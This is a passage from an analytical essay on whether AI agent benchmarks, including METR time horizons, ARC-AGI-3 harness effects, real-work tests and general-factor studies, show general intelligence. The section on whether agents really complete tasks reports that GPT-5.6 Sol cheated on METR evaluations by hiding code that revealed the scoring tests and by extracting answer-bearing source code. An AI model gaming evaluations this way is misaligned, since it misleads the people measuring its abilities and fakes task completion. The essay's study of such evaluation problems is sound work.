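| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
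| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long for the suite to measure reliably |

The horizon doubled at least eight times in about three years. Estimates of how fast it is doubling now depend on the period and tasks used. METR's January estimates of the doubling time are 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. With the older set of tasks, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days. Changing the tasks alone raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January figures are not final.

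The longest horizons are the least certain. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the suite, leaving few hard ones to distinguish between strong models.

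The human times are uncertain as well, and METR's analysis treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that assumption. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people remains untested. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend would look slower than it is.

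An exact trend in hours would still not be an exact measure of how ability is growing. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, where every degree is the same increase in temperature. Going from a one-hour horizon to two hours might require a larger or smaller improvement than going from eight to 16. The horizon can still be used to rank models, since a model that completes longer tasks is probably better at such tasks. But exponential growth in hours doesn't by itself show that ability is growing exponentially.

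*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, gives METR's newest measurement, based on a revised set of tests. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

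### Whether agents really complete these tasks

An agent that fails half the time hasn't mastered a task as an employer would expect a person to. Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only about three hours at 80%. (Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% figure at four hours.) If the curve in the example above held for very short tasks, the 99% horizon would be less than four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

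METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice of threshold affects how long the horizon is much more than how fast it grows. A 50% success rate can also be useful when results are easy to check, since a person can discard a bad one and run the agent again. However, rerunning GPT-5 would help with the third of tasks where its results were mixed, but not with the third where it failed every time.

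Cheating also casts doubt on the scores, because an agent can pass the automatic check without doing the task. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In some tasks the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on whether METR counted these attempts as failures, which lowers the estimate, or as successes, which raises it.

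The human times measure how long the honest solution takes. Cheating is arguably evidence of ability too, since finding a hidden test takes some ingenuity, but if a skilled person could find the shortcut in ten minutes, an agent that uses it on a 20-hour task has shown only that it can do ten minutes of work. The evidence that agents complete longer tasks is still strong for the series as a whole, because the growth from minutes to hours happened across many models and several companies. It is much weaker for any single figure above about 16 hours.

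### What a long task requires

METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they repeat something short. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says agents fail more because they often struggle to string actions together than because they lack the knowledge for any single step. The abstract of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

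But horizons could grow a lot without any new kind of ability. Suppose an agent has the same small chance, r, of making a fatal mistake for each minute a task would take a human. Its probability of finishing a t-minute task is then about e^(−rt), and its 50% horizon is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r. An agent with a one-hour horizon has about a 1.2% chance of a fatal mistake per minute, and reducing this to 0.07% gives a horizon of 16 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so an error rate that halved at regular intervals would produce the kind of exponential trend that METR reports.

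A constant error rate doesn't explain the whole pattern. It would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. For Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon was 16 hours, that would be just over five hours, but its 80% horizon was about three. Success falls more gradually with task length than a constant error rate implies. One reason may be that tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty, as they did for GPT-5.

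Defenders of the argument can also say that greater dependability is a sign of general ability. Nobody works for 16 hours without making a mistake, so finishing a long task depends on noticing and fixing mistakes, a skill that is useful in law and medicine as well as in programming. This seems right, and it supports the claim that long tasks require planning and error correction.

The evidence that longer tasks require breadth is much weaker. A person can spend 16 hours on a single program and use only what a good programmer knows. METR's tasks also require little background knowledge of the particular project, so that they are fair to people and agents new to it. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers. An employee who has spent a year on a project relies on habits and on lessons from conversations and past failures that no instruction sheet contains. An agent could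 do well on METR's tasks even if it could never build up this kind of knowledge. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero for a similar ability, long-term memory storage.

### From software to other work

The suite's emphasis on software may matter because there is reason to think programming isn't a fair sample of mental work. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics. Companies have trained their models heavily on such problems, and METR chose tasks that a program can score. The horizon may therefore be longest in the area where training is easiest.

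METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same trend in data from other benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and for operating a computer. Horizons in other domains were also growing exponentially, but their lengths were very different. The data from many of these benchmarks are less reliable than the software data. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

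This partly answers the objection. If only the skills that companies trained most heavily were improving, horizons in the other domains should have stayed flat, but they grew. Growth in many domains doesn't make an agent good in all of them, though. Suppose an agent's horizon is 16 hours in software and ten minutes in another kind of work, and both double every six months. The second will take more than three years to reach 16 hours. An average of the two would hide this gap, as the plain average did in the AGI Score.

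Judgment is harder to test, because a program can't easily score it. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, in September 2026, and one of the five tests was a set of conceptual arguments. In the November tests, according to Newsroom America, models had to rate philosophical arguments and did worse than people. They also had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of these useful. METR's staff design evaluations themselves, so they are well placed to judge, although they also know which models' work they would have to trust.

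Agents' results also depend on how people score the work. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. For example, a program can pass every test but be too badly organised for anyone else to maintain.

### Whether abilities rise together

Success at long software tasks would be stronger evidence of general ability if models that are good at one thing were reliably good at others. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this correlation in 1904 and proposed a general factor, a single statistical dimension, to account for it. This factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests.

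*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, applies the same method to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. He rescaled the benchmarks to have the same average and spread, calculated how strongly each pair correlated, and found the weighted sum of scores that captured the most variation. This sum is the first principal component, which he calls G.

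Eight of the benchmarks had enough scores to compare every pair, and all 28 correlations were positive, averaging 0.82. Krakauer then took the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, short programming problems and advanced science. After rescaling so that each benchmark contributed equally to the total variation, G accounted for 90% of it. Its weights on the five benchmarks were almost equal, so a model's G score is close to the average of its rescaled results.

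Part of this is an effect of time. Later models do better on almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across models from different years, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores because both increase with age. Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below the line. G still explained 77% of the variation. He compares this with a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found a factor that explained about 66%. They preferred to call what it measured achievement, not intelligence.

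Krakauer also argues that G is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, G explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four later models, including some that reason at length before answering. He concludes that AI is diversifying rather than moving toward AGI.

The evidence for this is thin. Four models are too few to establish a pattern across four benchmarks, and Krakauer accepts that he can't confirm the last result statistically. When he added the models one at a time and recalculated, the share stayed above 90%. Some of the decline could also come from the benchmarks, because once most models score above 90% on a test, little variation is left for any factor to explain.

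His other evidence of specialisation needs correcting for a mathematical effect. After subtracting G from the scores on five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. But G is nearly a plain average, and subtracting the average from five numbers leaves remainders that add up to zero, so if one is high, the others must on average be low. For five benchmarks with equal spread, the average correlation has to be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, even if the models don't specialise at all. The pairs that remain positive could be informative. Competition mathematics correlated with advanced science (+0.59), and school mathematics with programming (+0.53). The first correlation was much weaker among the models of mid-2024 (+0.13) than among those of the year before (+0.92), so these pairings may not last.

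The main limitation for the argument about agents is that none of these five benchmarks requires a model to act over many steps. Each programming problem requires one short function. Krakauer's data included SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs faults in real software projects, but only 21% of the models had a score on it, and he didn't use it to calculate G. His results suggest that models that are good at answering one kind of question tend to be good at answering others, but they provide little evidence about whether those models are also good agents.

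Other evidence on this link is mixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines a model's benchmark results into one general score, the Capabilities Index. Naam reports that, as a rule of thumb, the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on this index among the models METR has measured. Agent skill and general scores have risen together, though both have also risen with time. A separate Epoch AI analysis reportedly found a general dimension and a second one linked to agentic tasks, in which a model has to act. If so, two models with equal general scores can differ in how well they work as agents, and some progress on agents isn't progress on other abilities.

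### A shared factor without a shared mechanism

Even a strong general factor would not show that models contain a general ability. The factor describes differences between models, whereas a claim about general intelligence concerns what happens inside a single model. Large universities tend to have more physics books and more poetry books than small ones because they have bigger budgets. The sizes of the two collections therefore correlate, but buying physics books doesn't improve the poetry collection.

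A company with more computing power and data can raise its language model's scores in law, mathematics and programming at once, even if the model learns each subject separately. Models also train on overlapping text from the internet. Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for over a century. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise in test scores without a single general ability, if each test draws on a random sample of many small, independent abilities. Any two tests will share some of these abilities, so their scores correlate.

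Krakauer distinguishes a mechanistic G, which would come from something shared inside the models, such as their architecture, from a statistical one, which would come from shared data or from later models being better. He checked whether the same benchmarks stayed grouped together from one period to the next. Some did and some didn't, so he calls the verdict mixed. This test can't settle the question, because companies may have used the same training recipe throughout, which would keep the groups stable without any common mechanism. A more direct experiment would train one model further on a single skill, such as long programming tasks, and check whether its results in law or history improved.

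If agent scores and other abilities keep rising together, each is evidence of the other, even without a shared mechanism. A doctor can likewise treat a fever as evidence of infection without knowing how infection causes fever. But the reason for the correlation matters when companies change how they train. If the two rise together because companies improve everything at once, a company that spends most of its effort on agents could raise its agent scores and leave other abilities where they were. Its agent scores would then be weaker evidence of those other abilities.

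### Tests on real work

If long horizons on software tasks indicate general ability, agents should also do well at real jobs, including the parts that no benchmark designer selected. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

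Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures, with the two groups treated as three-hour and six-hour tasks, makes them easier to compare with METR's horizons. The October figures give a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. The March figures give 54 minutes and 13 minutes. On this rough estimate, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon rose by only a third. The 80% comparison could easily be wrong, because each curve is fitted to only two points and 17 minutes is far outside the range of the data. If it is right, the reply that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates holds for METR's tasks but not for OpenAI's.

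Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more detailed data. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting Epoch's index into METR's units gives roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He takes this gap as proof that the well-known charts mislead people about what AI can do.

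The gap is smaller than it looks, because METR times skilled outsiders, while the companies' internal estimates are based on someone who already knows the work. Naam notes that METR thought such an expert could be up to ten times faster, so a task that takes METR's outsider nine hours could take an insider less than one. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gaps are factors of about three and four, which still matter to anyone who plans to give an agent a day's work. The companies' data are also not a random sample of research work, because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents and may pick those they expect to succeed or those they find tedious.

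Success varied greatly with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These tasks all come from a single AI company, and success rates probably differ more between whole professions.

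The research firm SemiAnalysis tested agents in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. Its benchmark, GDPx, gives an agent up to eight hours for each task in a realistic workspace, where it may have to search thousands of files for the information it needs. The score is the share of tasks the agent completes successfully. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

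These scores are much lower than Astra's 72.6% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0. The two results are compatible because a whole job contains many steps, and each step adds to the risk of failure. A score of zero in law may therefore mean that agents do most of the work correctly but always miss something the scoring rule requires. Some failures also came from safety filters, which block requests that look dangerous, rather than from a lack of ability. The filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Astra moves into first place when SemiAnalysis leaves out the three fields where the filters interfered.

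Epoch AI tried a more direct comparison. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks that Epoch's staff do and judged the results by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None met it, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index. A model can raise its score by improving at any of the abilities the index covers, but to meet the standard for an employee, it has to do every part of a task acceptably.

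## Whether an agent's success belongs to the model or to the software around it

When an agent completes a task, part of the credit may belong to the software around the model, called the harness, or to the engineers who wrote it. Definitions of AGI don't settle how to divide the credit, because they apply to "a system" without specifying what the system includes. An agent usually combines a model from one company with a harness that anyone can change, so the same model could meet a definition in one harness but not in another.

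ARC Prize released an extreme example, a harness that scores 100% on every public game in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark by replaying human play. The
 system has learned nothing and would be useless in a new game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, uses this example to explain why the official leaderboard excludes scores on the public games.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that outside knowledge would help as little as possible. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter.

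Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. That is why it says humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

The score measures how few actions a player needs, not just whether the player wins. For each level it is

S = (h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, the median number among the testers who finished that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more, with level 1 having a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.

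Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each. An agent takes 10 actions on each of the first three levels and 20 on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0)/15 = 7/15, or 47%. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a long chain of reasoning before each move does not lower the score.

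### Astra's two scores

Since its weights are fixed, a language model can use earlier moves only if the harness includes them in its input. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes in its replies, but not the private reasoning that models such as GPT-6 Astra generate before replying. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Since one grid has 4,096 cells, this limit left room for at most 42 grids.

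The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses features generally available to OpenAI's customers. It preserves the private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary instead of deleting it, a step called compaction.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results of both harnesses on the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. Each row is a setting for how much the model reasons, and costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

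| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

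The 62.7% and 99.9% scores come from different effort settings. When the setting is the same, the harness makes a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. The small differences among the Provider Adapter scores probably mean little, because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

The bottom row is puzzling because the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning set to "none". If that setting switches private reasoning off completely, there was no reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain came from how the harness handled the rest of the conversation. Under the Standard harness, a model has to learn the game and also choose what to write down for later. Astra was unusually good at writing notes. It created a shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned, but it still lost more than a third of the available score.

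Both the model and the harness matter. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the Standard harness. Replacing it with Astra added 55 points, and changing the harness then added 36. But Astra's 98.6% can't be divided into fixed shares for the model and the harness, because a harness may help one model more than another. When OpenAI added preserved reasoning and compaction to Sol, its score on the public games rose by 25 points, from 13.3% to 38.3%.

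Before OpenAI published this experiment, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Sol's 7.8% score meant the model solved fewer than one in ten games that people could beat fairly easily. But the score doesn't measure the share of games solved, and the harness was partly responsible for the low result.

### What ARC Prize concluded

ARC Prize originally planned to keep harnesses out of its official scores because of an experiment with harnesses that researchers had built using three of the public games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Such a harness may contain its designers' understanding of particular games, which doesn't help in a different one.

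The Provider Adapter's gain is harder to dismiss, because nearly all of it came on games that OpenAI's engineers should not have seen. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet in July ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general-purpose settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the Standard harness, which it uses to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter, which it uses to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it.

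ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. The baseline leaves out testers who failed a level, so it represents the median successful player rather than the median person.

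ARC Prize still denied that such a result proves AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, an AGI must be able to learn these closed, rule-bound games, but a system that can learn them might still fail to learn how to run a restaurant. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the result was impressive and said the key unknown was how robustly Astra could build models of unfamiliar worlds.

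The choice of boundary even affects how close Astra comes to passing this limited test. ARC Prize says a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness. Astra doesn't meet that requirement by itself, but it nearly does with OpenAI's context management.

### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason to discount scores like 99.9%. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to make up for a serious weakness, which can create a "brittle illusion of general capability". Their main example is long context. A model that can't store anything permanently can still work on a large program if its harness puts the whole program into the input every time. They say this approach uses a lot of computing power, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

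Their other example is search. A harness can look up documents and add them to the input, so the model makes up fewer facts. But this hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training. It also hides the fact that the system has no growing memory of its own experience, since finding a fact in a database isn't the same as learning from past mistakes.

The Provider Adapter fits part of this description. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, distinguishes between processing long inputs, managing what goes into them (context management), and memory. Preserved reasoning and compaction are forms of context management. They carry Astra's conclusions from one move to the next, but the test didn't require it to remember one game while playing another. The 99.9% is therefore strong evidence that the combined system learns quickly within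 a game, but it is no evidence about long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero in the AGI Score.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory could be a module added to the original model that keeps adjusting the weights as the system gains experience. Their objection must therefore be to what current additions do, not to the use of additions. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly criticizes agents' memory for remaining largely external to the model instead of being a state that continuously evolves.

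### Which aids a fair comparison allows

One reply is that relying on a harness shouldn't count against a model's intelligence, because people rely on external aids too. A historian who takes notes in an archive isn't faking an ability to remember, and few engineers would agree to design a bridge without a computer.

The reply refutes the claim that external aids never count, but the historian could still learn a good deal without her notes. For Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, the key question is whether an aid extends an ability or substitutes for a missing one. He proposes retesting a system after a delay or without its aids and using the correlation r between the old and new scores to measure how well its pattern of strengths and weaknesses holds. The index (1 + r)/2 puts that correlation on a scale from 0 to 1.

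This index is flawed because it can't detect a uniform drop in scores. If every score halves when the aids are removed, the pattern is unchanged, so r = 1 and the system gets a perfect score despite losing half of every ability. Reynolds's second index is better suited to the question because it measures whether a system, without outside support, retains what someone taught it in an earlier session.

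For ARC-AGI-3, the fairest comparison starts from the human testers' conditions. They had no scratch pad and no computer to run code on, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A harness that preserves a model's reasoning therefore gives it something every human player had. By this standard, the Provider Adapter is closer to human conditions than the Standard harness, though a model can receive an exact copy of many earlier screens, which no person could memorise. Costs also differed, with ARC Prize paying people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, and Astra's 99.9% run costing about $342 per game.

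Tools that run code are a clearer advantage. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, since its testers had nothing similar. However, Astra wrote the programs itself after encountering the game, which is quite different from being given them by someone who already knew the rules. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes software built around this idea. It lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and revise its own instructions as it plays.

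Who supplied an aid, and when, therefore matters more than where it is stored. One workable rule is to count as part of the system everything that was in place before anyone chose the tasks and everything the system later builds for itself, but to exclude anything a person adds after seeing the tasks or close copies of them. This rule includes Astra's preserved reasoning and excludes the harness that replays human moves.

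Whether to allow general tools such as a calculator or a search engine depends on the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the abilities of a mind, so the AI system and the humans it is compared with should both work without them. OpenAI's Charter compares systems with humans at economically valuable work, and people at work have computers, so both should have their usual tools.

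### From one model to many

A harness can also call several models, so a group of models might be generally intelligent even if none of its members is. Eric Drexler developed this idea in 2019 under the name comprehensive AI services. Sotala (2020) summarizes a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a service that translates a book may need to know a great deal about history and engineering to do it well, but it stops when the translation is finished.

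A fixed collection of services isn't general, however large, because someone can always ask for something new. Drexler answers that research and development is a set of tasks that AI can automate. Suppose a mountain town wants avalanche forecasts for a single valley and no service provides them. Some services would gather snow and weather records, others would train a forecasting model, and others would test it against past avalanches. The town would then have a new service, and none of the services that built it would need to do anything beyond its own task. Drexler (2019) claims in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* that "automated service development is general intelligence". This places generality in the process that creates skills, much as Chollet's definition does.

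Drexler's collection of AI services could include agents, but it doesn't need one agent in charge. EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes him as calling agents "a class of service-providing products" rather than a necessary driver of progress.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a "patchwork AGI hypothesis", in which general ability first appears in groups of agents that individually fall short of AGI but have complementary skills and tools. One agent might find a supplier, hire a second to check the contract and pay a third to arrange delivery. The paper argues that the hypothesis deserves serious consideration, without claiming that it is certain to come true. A laboratory that tests each model separately could find nothing alarming and miss what the group can do, so the paper proposes controlled markets in which agents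 would trade under supervision.

Several definitions of AGI could apply to such a group. Legg and Hutter's broad notion of an agent would cover a thousand models behind a single interface. The Charter's definition uses the plural "systems" and is based on the work they do. A definition based on learning new skills efficiently would apply to Drexler's collection if the collection could produce new services quickly and from little data.

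The AGI Score is a harder case. Ten specialists that each got full marks for one of the ten abilities and zero for the rest would each have an AGI Score of 10%. A simple program that sent every test question to the right specialist would score 100%, which by definition is AGI. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that most complex tasks draw on several abilities. To understand a film, the specialist in sound would have to pass on a character's sarcastic tone as well as her words, and the specialist in vision would have to connect that tone with her expression. If the group can't do this, it will fail at ordinary tasks that the separate tests didn't cover. If it can, the fact that no member could do it alone is a poor reason to withhold the label, since no single region of a human brain could understand the film either.

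A collection is therefore one system if its members can combine their abilities without outside help. A company that owns several impressive models doesn't automatically have a patchwork AGI. AGI Society applied the same reasoning when it declined to credit Astra with a proof that a different OpenAI model produced. If an engineer has to choose the right model for each job and fix errors in how the models work together, some of the generality comes from the engineer.

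When many agents work together, it would be better to compare them with a team of professionals than with one. A large hospital can treat far more conditions than any one doctor, so showing that a thousand agents outperform a single professional isn't very informative.

### What a report of a score has to disclose

For an agent's score to be useful evidence about AGI, readers need to know what produced it. A report should state:

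- which model was used, at which reasoning setting, and whether the published score is the best of several;
- what the harness carries from one step to the next, and which tools and other models it provides;
- whether the people who wrote the harness had seen the tasks or similar ones, and whether the tasks were public;
- how many attempts the system made, and what they cost;
- what any person did during the run;
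- which aids the people in the comparison had.

Without this information, many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own earlier reports made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%. The same article reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6% and the live version as 99.99%. ARC Prize's table suggests that these figures came from different effort settings, since it lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort.

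The choice of games causes similar confusion. The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Sol's score came from the public games and the official score for Opus 5 from the semi-private ones. The two scores can't easily be converted. ARC Prize's paper calls the public games easier, while its current testing policy calls them harder. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness. If that is right, a good harness can raise an older model to Astra's level, but the figure comes from a company promoting its product. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that competition entries run offline for nine hours on a single graphics processor, while commercial models on the public games have no such limit.

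ARC Prize itself discloses most of the items on the list. It labels the harness, declares any tools, reports the cost and publishes replays of the games. Its policy also limits each run to $10,000, which all 12 of Astra's runs exceeded. The most useful addition would be scores for each harness with its parts removed one at a time. The Provider Adapter introduced preserved reasoning and compaction together, so the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

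## Whether acting in the world is how general intelligence is learned

A harness can carry GPT-6 Astra's conclusions from one move of a game to the next, but playing the game does not change the model's weights. Some researchers consider this the most serious gap between current agents and AGI, because they think a system acquires general ability by acting and seeing what happens. If they are right, agency is an ingredient of AGI, and training better agents is part of building it.

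### The argument from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known case for this view. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

1. Human-written data is running out as a source of new ability. In mathematics, programming and science, developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the text that could improve a strong model. Text also can't contain discoveries that nobody has made.
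2. Agents can generate new data by acting, and the data gets better as the agent does.
3. Feedback from the environment can replace human judgement of what the agent did.
4. Agents that learn over long periods from the results of their actions will therefore surpass people in many fields.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a program from Google DeepMind that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with software that checks each step. It then became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

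Silver and Sutton give no figures for the first premise, and an obvious reply is that companies can manufacture more data. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls this a big mistake because any simulated world is far simpler than the real one. Javed, his co-founder at a startup called Oak Lab, adds that people must decide which artificial data is worth having. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what the right data looks like, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. When the host objected that some self-driving car companies trained mostly in simulation, Javed replied that their engineers had to keep correcting the simulator against real roads. The need for those corrections makes simulation laborious, but it doesn't show that simulation fails.

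The second premise is clearly true where attempts are quick. AlphaProof could try a step and have it checked almost at once. If each of its 100 million proofs had been a one-day chemistry experiment, a thousand laboratories would have needed about 274 years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real drug trials take time however good the AI is.

Silver and Sutton's conclusion is also about exceeding human ability, which isn't the same as generality. By their own account, programs that learned from experience mastered Go, poker and StarCraft, but only in simulators with a clear score. Researchers largely dropped the approach when models trained on human text could do far more kinds of tasks. So far, breadth has come mainly from imitating human text. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to combine that breadth with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

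### Whether reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper that both men co-wrote, gives a reason to expect experience itself to produce a broad range of abilities. It proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. Legg and Hutter measured intelligence by adding up reward over many environments. Silver and colleagues think that a single environment is enough for general intelligence if it is as rich as the natural world, where an animal meets new trees, injuries and droughts throughout its life.

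TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls this thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says the paper repeats it without specific evidence. Vagueness is a danger because, for any behaviour, there is some reward function that it fits. Silver and colleagues anticipate this problem. They mean that the abilities would arise from ordinary goals, such as food or a clean kitchen, without a designer rewarding each ability separately. As a small example, AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and endgames solely from a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, given only at the end of a game.

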